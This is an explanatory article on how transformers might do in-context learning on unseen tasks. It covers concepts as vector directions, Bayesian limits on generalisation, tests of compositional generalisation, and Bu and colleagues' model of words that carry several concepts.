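# Out-of-distribution in-context learning in transformers: how tokens that carry several concepts can support unseen tasks

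## In-context learning and concepts as directions

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. For example, a large model will usually continue the text "Japan Tokyo, France Paris, China" with "Beijing". The prompt doesn't name the task, so only the two solved pairs, called demonstrations, show what it is. "China" is the query, the input that still needs an answer. If the demonstrations were "Japan yen, France euro", the correct answer to the same query would be "yuan".

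During training, an algorithm runs the model over a very large amount of text, compares its prediction at each point with the word that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. Training is over by the time a user types a prompt, so whatever the model picks up from the two country-capital pairs exists only in the temporary numbers it computes for that prompt, and a new prompt starts without them.

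A model can unsurprisingly match countries to capitals, since its training text contains many such pairs. It is harder to explain how a model can perform tasks that were not in its training. One possible explanation is that the model encodes each word as a sum of parts, one for each property of the word, so an unfamiliar task may be only a new combination of familiar parts. Evaluating this explanation requires some geometry and a basic understanding of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

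### Vectors, inner products and subspaces

A model first splits text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. It then assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. One can picture the vector as an arrow from the origin of a space with one dimension for each number.

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (1, 2) and (3, 1) it is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. It is positive when the vectors point broadly the same way, negative when they point broadly opposite ways, and zero when they are at right angles, or orthogonal, as (1, 2) and (2, −1) are. Dividing the inner product by the two vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on their lengths. A subspace is the set of all vectors one can get by scaling and adding some chosen vectors. One nonzero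 vector gives a line through the origin, and two vectors along different lines give a plane.

When concept directions are orthogonal, an inner product can measure one concept without interference from the others. Suppose that c and i are orthogonal vectors of length one, and that a word's vector is 3c + 2i. Its inner product with c is exactly 3, whatever the coefficient of i. If c and i had a cosine of 0.5, the inner product would be 4, and a quarter of it would come from i. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) cautions that concepts with orthogonal directions may still be logically or statistically related, even though the directions do not interfere in an inner product.

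### What happens in a transformer layer

A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has two steps. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. For every token vector h, the layer computes three new vectors by multiplying h by three matrices of weights: a query vector W_Q h, a key vector W_K h and a value vector W_V h. (The query vector shares its name with the query at the end of a prompt. The clash is unfortunate, but both terms are standard.) To update the last position, the layer takes the inner product of that position's query vector with the key vector at each position l, which gives a score s_l. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to one:

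weight on position l = exp(s_l) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_L))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Attention outputs the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so a position with a higher score contributes more of its content. Full-size models run many of these attention units, called heads, in parallel. *Provably Transformers Harness Multi-Concept Word Semantics for Efficient In-Context Learning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified transformer with one head.

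The second step, the feed-forward network, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Bu and colleagues' model uses ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The non-linearity lets the network do more than rescale and mix its inputs, because a unit can respond to one pattern and output zero for others.

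Neither step overwrites the token's vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the running total, which carries the vector from layer to layer, is the residual stream:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) split the residual stream of Qwen3-8B into its separate contributions. They found that the feed-forward steps typically subtract from a concept's direction in blocks 8 to 21 of 36 and add to it from block 22 on.

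After the last layer, the model compares the final vector h at the last position with an output vector g(y), called the "unembedding" of y, for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability of y is proportional to exp(h · g(y)). Directions therefore affect predictions directly. Adding a vector v to h changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by v · (g(queen) − g(king)), regardless of the original value of h.

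### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode concepts as directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives each concept its own vector c_i and defines a hidden state as the sum of these vectors, h = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n. The idea predates large language models. In 2013, researchers studying word vectors found that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so one direction represents gender across different word pairs.

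The word "Ferrari" illustrates how a word's vector can be a sum of concepts. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied independent component analysis to 300-dimensional word vectors. This method looks for axes along which the data vary as independently as possible. Many of the resulting axes had an obvious meaning, although the method used no information about meaning. "Ferrari" scored high on an axis for cars and another for Italian things, and "Kurosawa" scored high on axes for film and Japanese. They also found closely matching axes in BERT, an early transformer. However, the Ferrari example is not evidence about large language models, because its vectors came from a small, older kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector.

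The "dog" example comes from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), which estimated vectors for 957 concepts in Google's Gemma model using WordNet, a database of which things are kinds of which other things. Every mammal is an animal, and the vector for mammal already contains the one for animal, so "dog" is only loosely the sum of animal, mammal and further parts. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025), presenting the same paper at a conference, state the exact relationship as orthogonality between animal and the difference mammal − animal. So dog = animal + (mammal − animal) + (dog − mammal), where each bracket is a refinement at right angles to the broader concept. One reason to expect this is that moving a vector from bird towards fish should change the kind of animal without changing the probability that it is an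 animal.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why training on next words would produce such an arrangement. In its theoretical model, every token corresponds to a set of yes-or-no concepts, and a context settles some of them and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty and leaves gender open. For such a context, the log-odds of "king" against "queen" are h · (g(king) − g(queen)). If the language model has learned the same log-odds for "man" against "woman" in every context that leaves gender open, then g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have equal inner products with all those contexts. The two differences must therefore be parallel within the subspace that the contexts span.

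Equal log-odds in every context is a strong assumption, so Jiang and colleagues give a second argument. When the context determines gender, the probability of the wrong word should be zero. An exponential never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the inner products further from zero, which turns all the gender differences towards one direction. They proved this for a simplified part of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. In Meta's LLaMA-2, the alignment was weaker but still visible, and differences for separate concepts were almost orthogonal. Jiang and colleagues note that their conditions for orthogonality can fail in real models.

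Bu and colleagues condensed this literature into two regularities: features of the same concept have positive inner products, and features of unrelated concepts are nearly orthogonal. The first regularity also applies to opposite values of a concept. For example, the vectors for positive and negative sentiment differ, but both contain a part common to anything about sentiment.

### How well the geometry holds up

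The largest recent measurement is mostly consistent with this. Scherbakov and colleagues had language models write about two million short stories in matched pairs, with one story showing a concept and the other its opposite, such as honesty and deception. For each of 1,036 concept pairs, they took the difference between a model's average internal vectors for the two sides, using models from three families. Within groups of related concepts, the average cosine between these differences ranged from 0.35 for creativity and imagination to 0.76 for cooperation and compromise. For random sets of concepts, it was about 0.07.

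Those cosines compare one contrast with another, whereas Bu and colleagues' assumption concerns two values of a single concept. Another result in the same paper is closer to that assumption. In Qwen3-8B, the component shared by the two sides of a pair is nearly orthogonal to the contrast between them, and in the middle layers it is typically 0.95 times as long as the contrast. This implies a clearly positive cosine between the two sides, roughly 0.57. However, the concepts all concern AI behaviour and human character, and the vectors are averages over whole stories, so the result may not apply to single words such as "Ferrari".

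Near-orthogonality is much weaker evidence than it looks, because random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are also nearly orthogonal. In 2,048 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2B's space, two random vectors have an average absolute cosine of about 0.02. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* therefore argues that the orthogonality results of Park and colleagues are trivially true in high dimensions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) make much the same criticism in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. This is a fair objection to the claim that models organise meaning by right angles. It matters less for the explanation of unseen tasks, which needs parts that do not interfere with one another, whether that separation comes from chance or from learning. Chance would not explain the positive inner products within a concept.

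If anything, random sets of concepts overlap more than chance predicts. The strongest shared direction in Scherbakov and colleagues' collection, which runs roughly from bad to good, accounts for nearly a quarter of the total squared length in each model and probably for most of the 0.07. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that linearity alone does not guarantee right angles, since distinct features can have almost the same direction unless the vectors involved also have lengths close to one.

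*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for hierarchies like the one behind "dog". Words close together in WordNet also tend to appear near each other in text. From that alone, Nava and Wyart derive vectors whose main axes separate plants from animals first, then birds from fish. The same pattern appears in word2vec, a simple word-vector method, and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. On this account, the geometry is real, but the model doesn't need any special machinery for hierarchies. Park and colleagues' method is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) aims to remove that limit, with cases like Babe Ruth and baseball player.

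Not every concept is represented as a direction. Lee and colleagues separate a strong hypothesis, that all features are linear, from a weak one, that some are. The strong hypothesis has clear counterexamples. Several models place the days of the week on a circle, and numbers in addition problems on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak hypothesis is hard to refute because any nonlinear feature can be treated as an exception, so Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. Their survey also shows that results depend on the choice of example. Studies find a linear relation from country to capital, a pairing that is very common in text, but not from company to chief executive, which is rarer, so "Japan Tokyo"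 is a favourable example. The proofs of linearity, including that of Jiang and colleagues, apply only to the last layer, and nobody has explained why experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

The prompt can also rearrange the geometry. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the only valid order of the weekdays was a scrambled one, then read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma, distances between the representations of the days correlated at 0.87 with the scrambled order and at −0.03 with the usual one. When the prompt described a tree instead, the representations of the same seven days were arranged by depth in the tree. The effect was weak or absent in smaller models. The vector at the day's own token could still carry the normal order, so these results don't refute a theory that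 starts from fixed word vectors. Such a theory describes the input to a computation that can later build quite different structures.

The geometry does not describe that computation. Lee and colleagues distinguish between a feature being present in a model's vectors and the model using it to produce an answer, and in-context learning depends on the use. The vector for "Japan" has many parts, and as Bu and colleagues observe, the same words can indicate different tasks in different prompts, so the transformer has to pick out the part that the demonstrations share. If training on some combinations of parts teaches it to do that, the skill might carry over to combinations it has not seen. This leaves the question of whether the geometry can explain success on tasks that were not in training.

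## What counts as an unseen task

A prompt can differ from the training data in many ways, and only some of them make its task new. Researchers call all of these differences out-of-distribution, meaning that the test prompts come from a different distribution than the training prompts. A claim that a model "generalises out of distribution" is therefore hard to judge without knowing what changed.

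### What can change between training and test

The mildest change is new inputs for a known task. For example, a model trained to reverse the letters of words might be given "lantern", a word that was not in its training examples for this task. This is usually called covariate shift, which *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes as a change in the inputs while the relation between input and label stays fixed.

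A test can also change how often known concepts appear. Bu and colleagues trained their small transformer on two concepts in equal shares, then tested it with 80% of one and 20% of the other. The mixture can change within a prompt too. In their example "Japan sakura, China", the answer could be "peony" (a national flower) or "panda" (a national symbol), because the single demonstration fits both concepts. Adding a second demonstration with France and the iris leaves only the national flower concept. Prompt length can vary as well. They trained the same transformer on prompts with four demonstrations and tested it on prompts with two or five.

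None of these changes alters the task, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats generalisation across prompts and generalisation across tasks as different problems.

The simplest kind of unseen task belongs to a family the model has trained on. In linear regression, a task is a vector w, and each demonstration pairs an input x with the answer w · x plus a little noise. In one dimension, "multiply by 3" is a new task for a model that trained only on "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5". A new w can still lie within the region that training covered. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, drew their test vectors from the same bell-shaped distribution as their training vectors. Goddard and colleagues tested outside the training region by training on vectors from one cap of a sphere and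 testing on the rest of it.

A recombined task has parts that each occurred in training, but never together. Bu and colleagues represent each concept with two feature vectors, one for each of two opposite values. Half the sum of these vectors, a, marks the concept, and half their difference, b, marks the value. They trained their model on words built from a₁ ± b₁ and a₂ ± b₂, and in one test used words built from a₁ ± b₂ and a₂ ± b₁.

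Finally, a task may need a part that was missing from training. A model trained only to shift letters along the alphabet has not practiced reversing them, and it isn't obvious that rearranging the operations it knows would help.

### A four-way division

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested the distinction between recombined tasks and missing parts in a controlled experiment. They trained models from scratch on strings of letters to study chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Each prompt contains a string and a sequence of operations to apply from left to right. One operation, F1, replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping round after Z, so APPL becomes NCCY. Another, F2, moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA.

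| Class | Sequences in training | Test sequence | Correct steps for APPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | F1 F2 | F1 F2 | NCCY, CCYN |
| Compositional | F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | NCCY, APPL |
| Partly out of distribution | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | NCCY, CCYN |
| Wholly out of distribution | F2 F2 | F1 F1 | NCCY, APPL |

The compositional class corresponds to a recombined task, and the last two rows correspond to tasks with an untrained part. Zhao and colleagues also score how novel a test case is. They add a penalty β for each operation missing from training, a penalty γ if the whole sequence is missing, and a further penalty for each letter in a position where it never appeared in training. Without letter penalties, the four rows score 0, γ, β + γ and 2β + γ.

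They treat strings the same way. For a model trained on APPL, PALP has familiar letters in a new order, APPY has a new letter, and APP and APPLE have different lengths. If the operations stay the same, these strings are new inputs for a known task.

A general theorem in the same paper bounds a model's test error by its training error plus 2B times the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, where B is the largest possible loss. This distance reaches its maximum of 1 when the training and test data have no cases in common. For any unseen sequence, the bound is therefore at least 2B, which is more than the worst possible error. The theorem cannot be used to distinguish a recombined task from a wholly new one, so the division into classes is needed for that.

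These prompts name the operations, whereas in-context learning requires the model to infer the task from demonstrations. The same classes apply in that setting, but success rates may differ because a model can fail at a new in-context task either by misidentifying it or by being unable to perform it.

### Why success on a new task should be impossible

There is a simple argument that no well-trained model should be able to do a task absent from its training. It starts from the Bayesian account of in-context learning, which Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. On this account, the model infers a hidden concept that the demonstrations share and uses it to predict.

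Let π(θ) be the share of training prompts that come from task θ, and let D be the demonstrations in the current prompt. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each task after seeing D, called the posterior:

p(θ | D) = π(θ) p(D | θ) / Σ π(θ′) p(D | θ′)

The sum runs over all tasks θ′. A model with the lowest possible training loss must predict as if it weighted each task by this posterior. If θ never occurred in training, π(θ) is zero, so its posterior is also zero, however well θ fits the demonstrations. More demonstrations don't help, because they don't change π(θ), only the factor it is multiplied by.

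Raventós and colleagues give the exact form for regression with a finite list of equally common training vectors w₁, …, w_M. The best estimate of w is a weighted average of the list, and the weight of each wᵢ is proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors of wᵢ on the demonstrations) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose that the list contains only "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 2", that σ² is 0.25, and that the true task is "multiply by 3". After one demonstration, with input 1 and answer 3, the squared errors are 4 and 1. The weights are then proportional to e⁻⁸ and e⁻², and the estimate is about 1.998. Further demonstrations push it closer to 2 and never past it. An average can land on a new task that lies between old ones, such as "multiply by 1.5", but not reliably. Both old tasks fit that one equally well, so as demonstrations accumulate, the noise tends to tip nearly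 all the weight onto one of them.

Goddard and colleagues make the same argument for a continuous range of tasks. When all training vectors lie in a cap of the sphere, the posterior has no weight outside the cap, so the optimal estimator can at best return the vector in the cap closest to the true one.

A task that is rare in training is much easier to learn in context than one that is absent. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) bounds the error of the optimal predictor after T demonstrations. The part of the bound that depends on the training mixture is proportional to log(1/π(θ)) / T, where π(θ) is the share of training prompts that come from task θ. The logarithm is 6.9 for a task that makes up one in a thousand training prompts and 13.8 for one in a million, so a task a thousand times rarer needs only about twice as many demonstrations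 to make this part equally small. At π(θ) = 0 the logarithm is infinite, and a sharper version of the theorem shows that the error no longer vanishes as T grows. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction for experiments, separating learning a novel task from recovering one that was in the training data.

Some experiments gave the results that the argument predicts. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model on some mathematical functions and tested it on others. The model performed much like a method that picks a function from the range covered in pretraining and fits it to the demonstrations. After pretraining on several kinds of function, the model tended to use whichever kind gave a low error on the test prompt.

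### Which premise to give up

Models sometimes succeed on new tasks, so at least one premise of the argument must be false in those cases. Explanations differ over which one.

One candidate is the premise that training reaches the optimum. Raventós and colleagues found that with enough different training tasks, a transformer departs from the optimal estimator for those tasks and solves new regression tasks. Goddard and colleagues report a similar departure outside the cap and attribute the success directly to the model's failure to fit the Bayesian solution. This is odd because a model that did better on its training objective would do worse on the new tasks.

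Azizian and Hasan instead question which distribution should count as the prior. They distinguish the finite list of tasks in the training data from the wider distribution those tasks were drawn from. A model that generalises well acts like the optimal predictor for the wider distribution, where a task missing from the list can still have positive probability. This account covers new tasks from a known family, but not a vector outside Goddard and colleagues' cap, which has zero probability under the wider distribution too.

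Bu and colleagues treat a task as something that can be divided into parts. If a model handles those parts separately, it may still handle a combination that was absent from training. Tasks are also divisible in accounts where a model adds a task direction to a word or chains simple rules across layers.

Decomposition alone doesn't refute the argument, though, because the optimal predictor could still give an absent combination zero weight. Success is still possible because, with little noise, a prompt from a new task is so improbable in training that a model could answer it in any way with almost no increase in training loss. In Bu and colleagues' theory, the trained transformer makes almost no errors on its training distribution or on the permitted recombinations. Unlike the regression models, it doesn't need to fit the training data badly to succeed on new tasks.

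The remaining premise is that the test task is new. This is often the hardest premise to establish in experiments with large language models.

### Newton and Edison

Bu and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1, a commercial model, a prompt in which Isaac Newton reports having "designed a machine to capture sunlight", followed by Thomas Edison's name. The model continued with "Today I invented a lamp that shines without fire." They interpret the prompt as combining two concepts, inventors and their inventions and making up a story, that may be unlikely to appear together in training.

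If that is right, the example is a recombined task. Newton, Edison, inventions and fictional stories are all familiar, and only their combination would be new. But a combination that seldom appears still appears sometimes, and the Bayesian account can explain rare tasks. The training text plausibly included fictional diaries of famous scientists.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the combination appeared in training, because the company has not published the training data. Zhao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. Even with full access, the question would take time to settle. A search for the exact words would miss a passage in which Galileo describes an imaginary telescope, and that passage could teach the same task. To show that the combination was absent, a researcher would need a definition of the task precise enough to decide whether any given passage counts,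 and would have to apply it to the whole training set.

The answer is also weak evidence of invention. Edison is famous for the electric lamp, so a model could produce this sentence by recalling that fact and copying the style of the demonstration. The example illustrates Bu and colleagues' idea but cannot test their theory, because with one demonstration and no single correct continuation, there is no error rate to measure.

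To properly test a model on an unseen task, researchers need to control what it has already seen. Zhao and colleagues mostly trained models from scratch. They also fine-tuned (further trained) existing models on artificial data, on which those models had previously answered at random.

### When a new combination computes an old function

Controlling the training data is still not enough to guarantee that a task is unseen, because different sequences of operations can compute the same function. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) call this composition equivalence in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. Two sequences F and F′ are equivalent over a set of inputs if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in the set. For example, an operation that does nothing can go in any of seven places in a sequence of six other operations without changing the result, so the 5,040 orderings of all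 seven operations compute at most 720 different functions.

In the letter experiment, for example, shifting letters along the alphabet and rotating their positions commute, so F1 F2 and F2 F1 both turn APPL into CCYN. Models that Zhao and colleagues trained on only one order gave the correct final answer for the other order every time, but the intermediate steps were always wrong. When the researchers paired F2 with reversal, where order does matter, the models never got the swapped order right. The novelty score gives both cases the same γ because it depends only on whether the sequence appeared in training.

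Pruthi and colleagues argue that a combination should count as unseen only if its overall function is new. To test how much this matters, they trained small GPT-2-style transformers on sequences of two to six operations and tested them on sequences held out of training. Here too, the prompt names the operations. "Direct" models learned only from final outputs, while "step-by-step" models also learned from intermediate ones. One dataset used six random one-to-one letter substitutions, and the researchers found no two sequences of these with the same function. The other used six string operations, including sorting, extracting vowels and returning the most frequent letter, which often give the same result when applied in a different order.

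On the letter substitutions, direct models scored 0% on new sequences of every length, despite perfect accuracy on the training data. Adding an operation that does nothing, which created many equivalent sequences, made their performance nearly perfect. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect with or without this operation when training and test sequences had the same length. A transformer can therefore compute a new function from known operations, but in these experiments it needed training on the intermediate results.

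The string operations needed a more elaborate control. The researchers ran every pair of sequences on 1,000 random inputs and linked two sequences if their outputs matched on at least 1% of them. Sequences linked directly or through others formed one equivalence class. The researchers then split the data so that no class appeared in both training and test, and reintroduced overlap in stages by swapping about half the members of some classes. In one series of runs with six operations, direct models had an accuracy of 0.4% with no overlap, 10% when half the test sequences had an equivalent in training, 45% at 70% overlap and 78% at full overlap.

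The 1% rule is very strict. Because links form chains, a class can contain two sequences whose outputs never match, so the split without overlap removes much more than true equivalents. Pruthi and colleagues chose the low threshold deliberately, and their results at higher thresholds support the choice. Without overlap, accuracy was 28% when a link required matches on half the inputs, 68% when it required three quarters, and 84% when it required 95%. Accuracy was below the threshold in each case, as one would expect if the model gave the output of the most similar sequence it knew, although the figures don't prove that it did.

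A test can also be unfair in the opposite direction. If sorting never came first in the training sequences, a model may fail when it does, even though it has practised sorting elsewhere. Pruthi and colleagues call this a problem of module coverage, a module being a single operation. For sequences of k operations, they measure it as

D = (1/k) Σ KL(test distribution at position j ‖ training distribution at position j)

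where the sum runs over positions j = 1 to k. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when the test favours operations that training rarely put in that position. A similar measure covers adjacent pairs of operations.

To vary D, the researchers began with equal sampling weights, then favoured half the operations at each position in training and the other half in the test. At the strongest setting, the weights were 11 and 0.05. Accuracy fell steadily as D rose, for both direct and step-by-step models. The bias also reduced the number of distinct sequences, from 360 to 50 in one setting, so the researchers compared the results with unbiased samples that had equally few sequences. The loss of accuracy came almost entirely from coverage on the letter substitutions, but from both coverage and reduced variety on the string operations.

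Equivalence also matters for pretrained models. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama3-8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with several solutions to each problem. When the fine-tuning data included some solutions to a problem, accuracy on its other solutions usually improved substantially, but accuracy barely improved on problems with no solutions in the data. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern. The researchers do not claim that equivalence is the only cause, because they could not control the structure of real programs as they had with artificial ones.

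By this functional standard, even Bu and colleagues' recombined task is a borderline case. Their model trains on the words a₁ ± b₁ and a₂ ± b₂, and the sign in front of b determines the correct answer. One fixed rule, taking the sign of the word's inner product with b₁ + b₂, gives the correct answer for these words and for the recombined words a₁ ± b₂ and a₂ ± b₁, as long as the words carry no other relevant features. The recombined task may therefore require no new function, even though its combinations of parts are new. Bu and colleagues class the change as a shift in the data.

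## A mathematical model of words that carry several concepts

Bu and colleagues take the parts a and b in their recombined words from what they call the polysemous word model, which describes the vectors that their transformer receives. All their theorems assume this model.

### Words as sums of features

The model starts with a dictionary of K features, each of them a vector. To make a word, Bu and colleagues draw a list z of K zeros and ones, where a one means that the word has that feature. They then add up the vectors of those features and a little random noise:

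x = Mz + noise

M is the matrix whose columns are the K feature vectors. If z has ones in positions 3 and 50, for example, x is column 3 plus column 50 plus noise. The same z also produces a label vector for the word:

y = Qz + noise

The second dictionary, Q, holds the label features. Because x and y share z, a word's label contains an answer for every task concept the word has.

Tasks can use K₁ of the concepts. Each of these has two opposite values, which could be positive and negative sentiment, and Bu and colleagues write their feature vectors as μ⁺ and μ⁻. The rest of the dictionary consists of irrelevant features, which occur in words but have no label, so their columns in Q are zero. All the word feature vectors have the same length. The two vectors for a concept have a positive inner product, and all other pairs are orthogonal.

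In Bu and colleagues' simulation, K is 104 and K₁ is 2, so four features belong to the two task concepts and 100 are irrelevant. The vectors have 1,000 entries, and every feature has length 10.

The noise adds an independent random number with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of the 1,000 entries. Its typical length is therefore √(1,000 × 0.01²), or about 0.32, but along any single direction it is typically only 0.01, a thousandth of a feature's length. Bu and colleagues say that the noise represents linguistic ambiguity or flaws in a model's representations, but noise this small will practically never turn one value into its opposite. A word's features that are unrelated to the task are a harder problem for the transformer.

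### The concept part and the label part

In this notation, the parts a and b of each task concept are

a = (μ⁺ + μ⁻) / 2 and b = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / 2

so μ⁺ = a + b and μ⁻ = a − b. The concept part a is common to both values, and only the sign of the label part b tells them apart. The two parts are orthogonal:

a · b = (μ⁺ + μ⁻) · (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / 4 = (‖μ⁺‖² − ‖μ⁻‖²) / 4 = 0

Here ‖μ⁺‖ is the length of μ⁺. The result is zero because the two features are assumed to have equal lengths, so it is not a separate finding about language models. With lengths of 10 and 8, a · b would be 9.

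The lengths of a and b follow from two equations:

‖a‖² + ‖b‖² = ‖μ⁺‖² and ‖a‖² − ‖b‖² = μ⁺ · μ⁻

In the simulation, the cosine between μ⁺ and μ⁻ is 0.5, so the right-hand sides are 100 and 50. This gives ‖a‖² = 75 and ‖b‖² = 25, so a has length about 8.66 and b has length 5. In the plane containing both features, one can write μ⁺ as (8.66, 5) and μ⁻ as (8.66, −5).

The second equation also shows that a positive inner product between opposite values means a is longer than b. The choice of 0.5 is reasonable because Scherbakov and colleagues' measurements in Qwen3-8B imply a cosine of roughly 0.57. Label features split in the same way, into a concept part c and a label part d.

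### Prompts with a shared concept

A prompt consists of L demonstrations, each a word vector with its label vector, followed by a query word without a label. To generate a prompt, Bu and colleagues randomly pick a task concept for all the words to share, which they call the "co-concept". Each word gets one of the concept's two values with equal probability. Every other feature in the dictionary appears in each word with probability 1/K.

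Suppose the task concepts are sentiment and formality, and the shared concept is sentiment. One demonstration might pair a positive word that has an irrelevant feature with a label that contains only "positive". Another might pair a word that is both negative and formal with a label that contains both "negative" and "formal". The second demonstration fits both tasks, and only the rest of the prompt shows that the task is sentiment.

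The transformer outputs a single number, and its answer is correct if that number has the same sign as the query's value. The task is therefore a yes-or-no classification, which is much simpler than producing a word such as "Beijing". The labels also keep the same meaning across prompts, since μ⁺ always goes with the same label feature. The demonstrations show which concept matters, but the transformer never has to learn a new labelling scheme from them.

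In the simulation, each word has 102 chances of gaining an extra feature, each with probability 1/104, so it gains about one on average. Nearly all of these extra features are irrelevant to the tasks, so a word rarely has more than one feature that a task could use. If the draws are independent, only about one word in 52 has both task concepts, and the chance that all five words in a prompt also share the second concept is about one in 400 million. Prompts that fit two tasks, like "Japan sakura, China", therefore almost never appear in the simulated training data.

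The formal definition of the word model gives a slightly different frequency, proportional to (log log K)/K, which is about 1.5/K for K = 104, up to a constant. The difference probably matters little, because Bu and colleagues say their theory allows a wider range of probabilities and that they chose simple ones for presentation.

A single irrelevant feature can make a demonstration with the wrong value of the shared concept more similar to the query than one with the right value. Ignoring noise, two words with no irrelevant features in common have an inner product of 100 if their values of the shared concept match and 50 if they are opposite. Each irrelevant feature that both words have adds 100. A demonstration with the wrong value and one such feature in common with the query therefore has an inner product of 150 with it, compared with 100 for a demonstration that has only the right value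 in common. So attention has to learn during training to compare words by the relevant part.

### Topic models and word senses

Bu and colleagues describe their prompt distribution as a special version of two older topic models, probabilistic latent semantic analysis and latent Dirichlet allocation. A topic model treats a document as a mixture of topics, each of which makes some words more likely. In Bu and colleagues' version, the prompt corresponds to the document and the shared concept to a topic.

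The idea of a word vector as a sum of a few parts also has a history. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied methods that give each word a single vector, even if it has several senses. They argued that the vector for "tie" is approximately

v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie, clothing) + α₂ v(tie, drawn match) + …

where each vector on the right is the one that "tie" would have if that sense had its own spelling. Their theoretical model of text implies that a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average context in which the word occurs. If 70% of the occurrences of "tie" concern clothing and 30% concern matches, its average context is 0.7 times the clothing context plus 0.3 times the match context. A linear transformation preserves those weights, so each α is the share of occurrences that have that sense.

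To test this, Arora and colleagues merged random pairs of words into artificial words with two known senses, retrained the vectors and compared them with the predicted sums. For GloVe, a standard word-vector method, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with ten merged pairs and still 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

Arora and colleagues then used a method called sparse coding to find a common set of about 2,000 basic vectors and express each 300-dimensional word vector as a combination of at most five of them. The five for "tie" were close to words about clothing, sports seasons, goalless matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera vector is presumably an error, since they report that the last one or two vectors for a word are often wrong.

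Bu and colleagues' model is also a form of sparse coding, but with cruder weights. Each entry of z is either zero or one, whereas Arora and colleagues' weights vary with how often a word has each sense. In Bu and colleagues' model, a sense that accounts for one use in a thousand would therefore contribute as much to the vector as the main sense.

### "Bank" and "dog"

The sums for "tie" and "dog" have the same form but different meanings. A particular use of "tie" normally has one sense, and the weights reflect how often each sense occurs. A dog, however, is always both an animal and a mammal, so these two properties don't make the word "dog" ambiguous.

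Linguists would not normally call "bank" polysemous either. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod, 2024) gives it as an example of homonymy, where unrelated meanings share a spelling and pronunciation. A polysemous word has related senses. For example, "book" can mean a physical object or the text that an author wrote. In Bu and colleagues' model, "bank", "book" and "dog" would all have several ones in z.

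The model does not distinguish a word's senses from a thing's properties. In a prompt about money, the river meaning of "bank" does not apply, while a dog in a prompt about pets is still a mammal. The model cannot mark a feature as ruled out by the context, and because x and y share z, even the label for "bank" could contain an answer about rivers. This is harmless for the task of finding the shared concept, since the transformer has to ignore the other features in either case. However, evidence about word senses, such as Arora and colleagues' results, therefore supports a theory about properties only indirectly.

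According to Grindrod, real transformers do not sharply separate related senses from unrelated ones either, because every token starts from one fixed vector. In BERT, the nearest neighbours of the fixed vector for "rock" include "stone" and "boulder", but also "pop" and "punk". A common starting point seems natural for the related senses of "book" but odd for the unrelated senses of "rock". Processing the context restores some of the distinction. Grindrod cites a study by Nair and colleagues, who found that the distances between a word's senses in BERT correlate with human judgments of how closely related the senses are.

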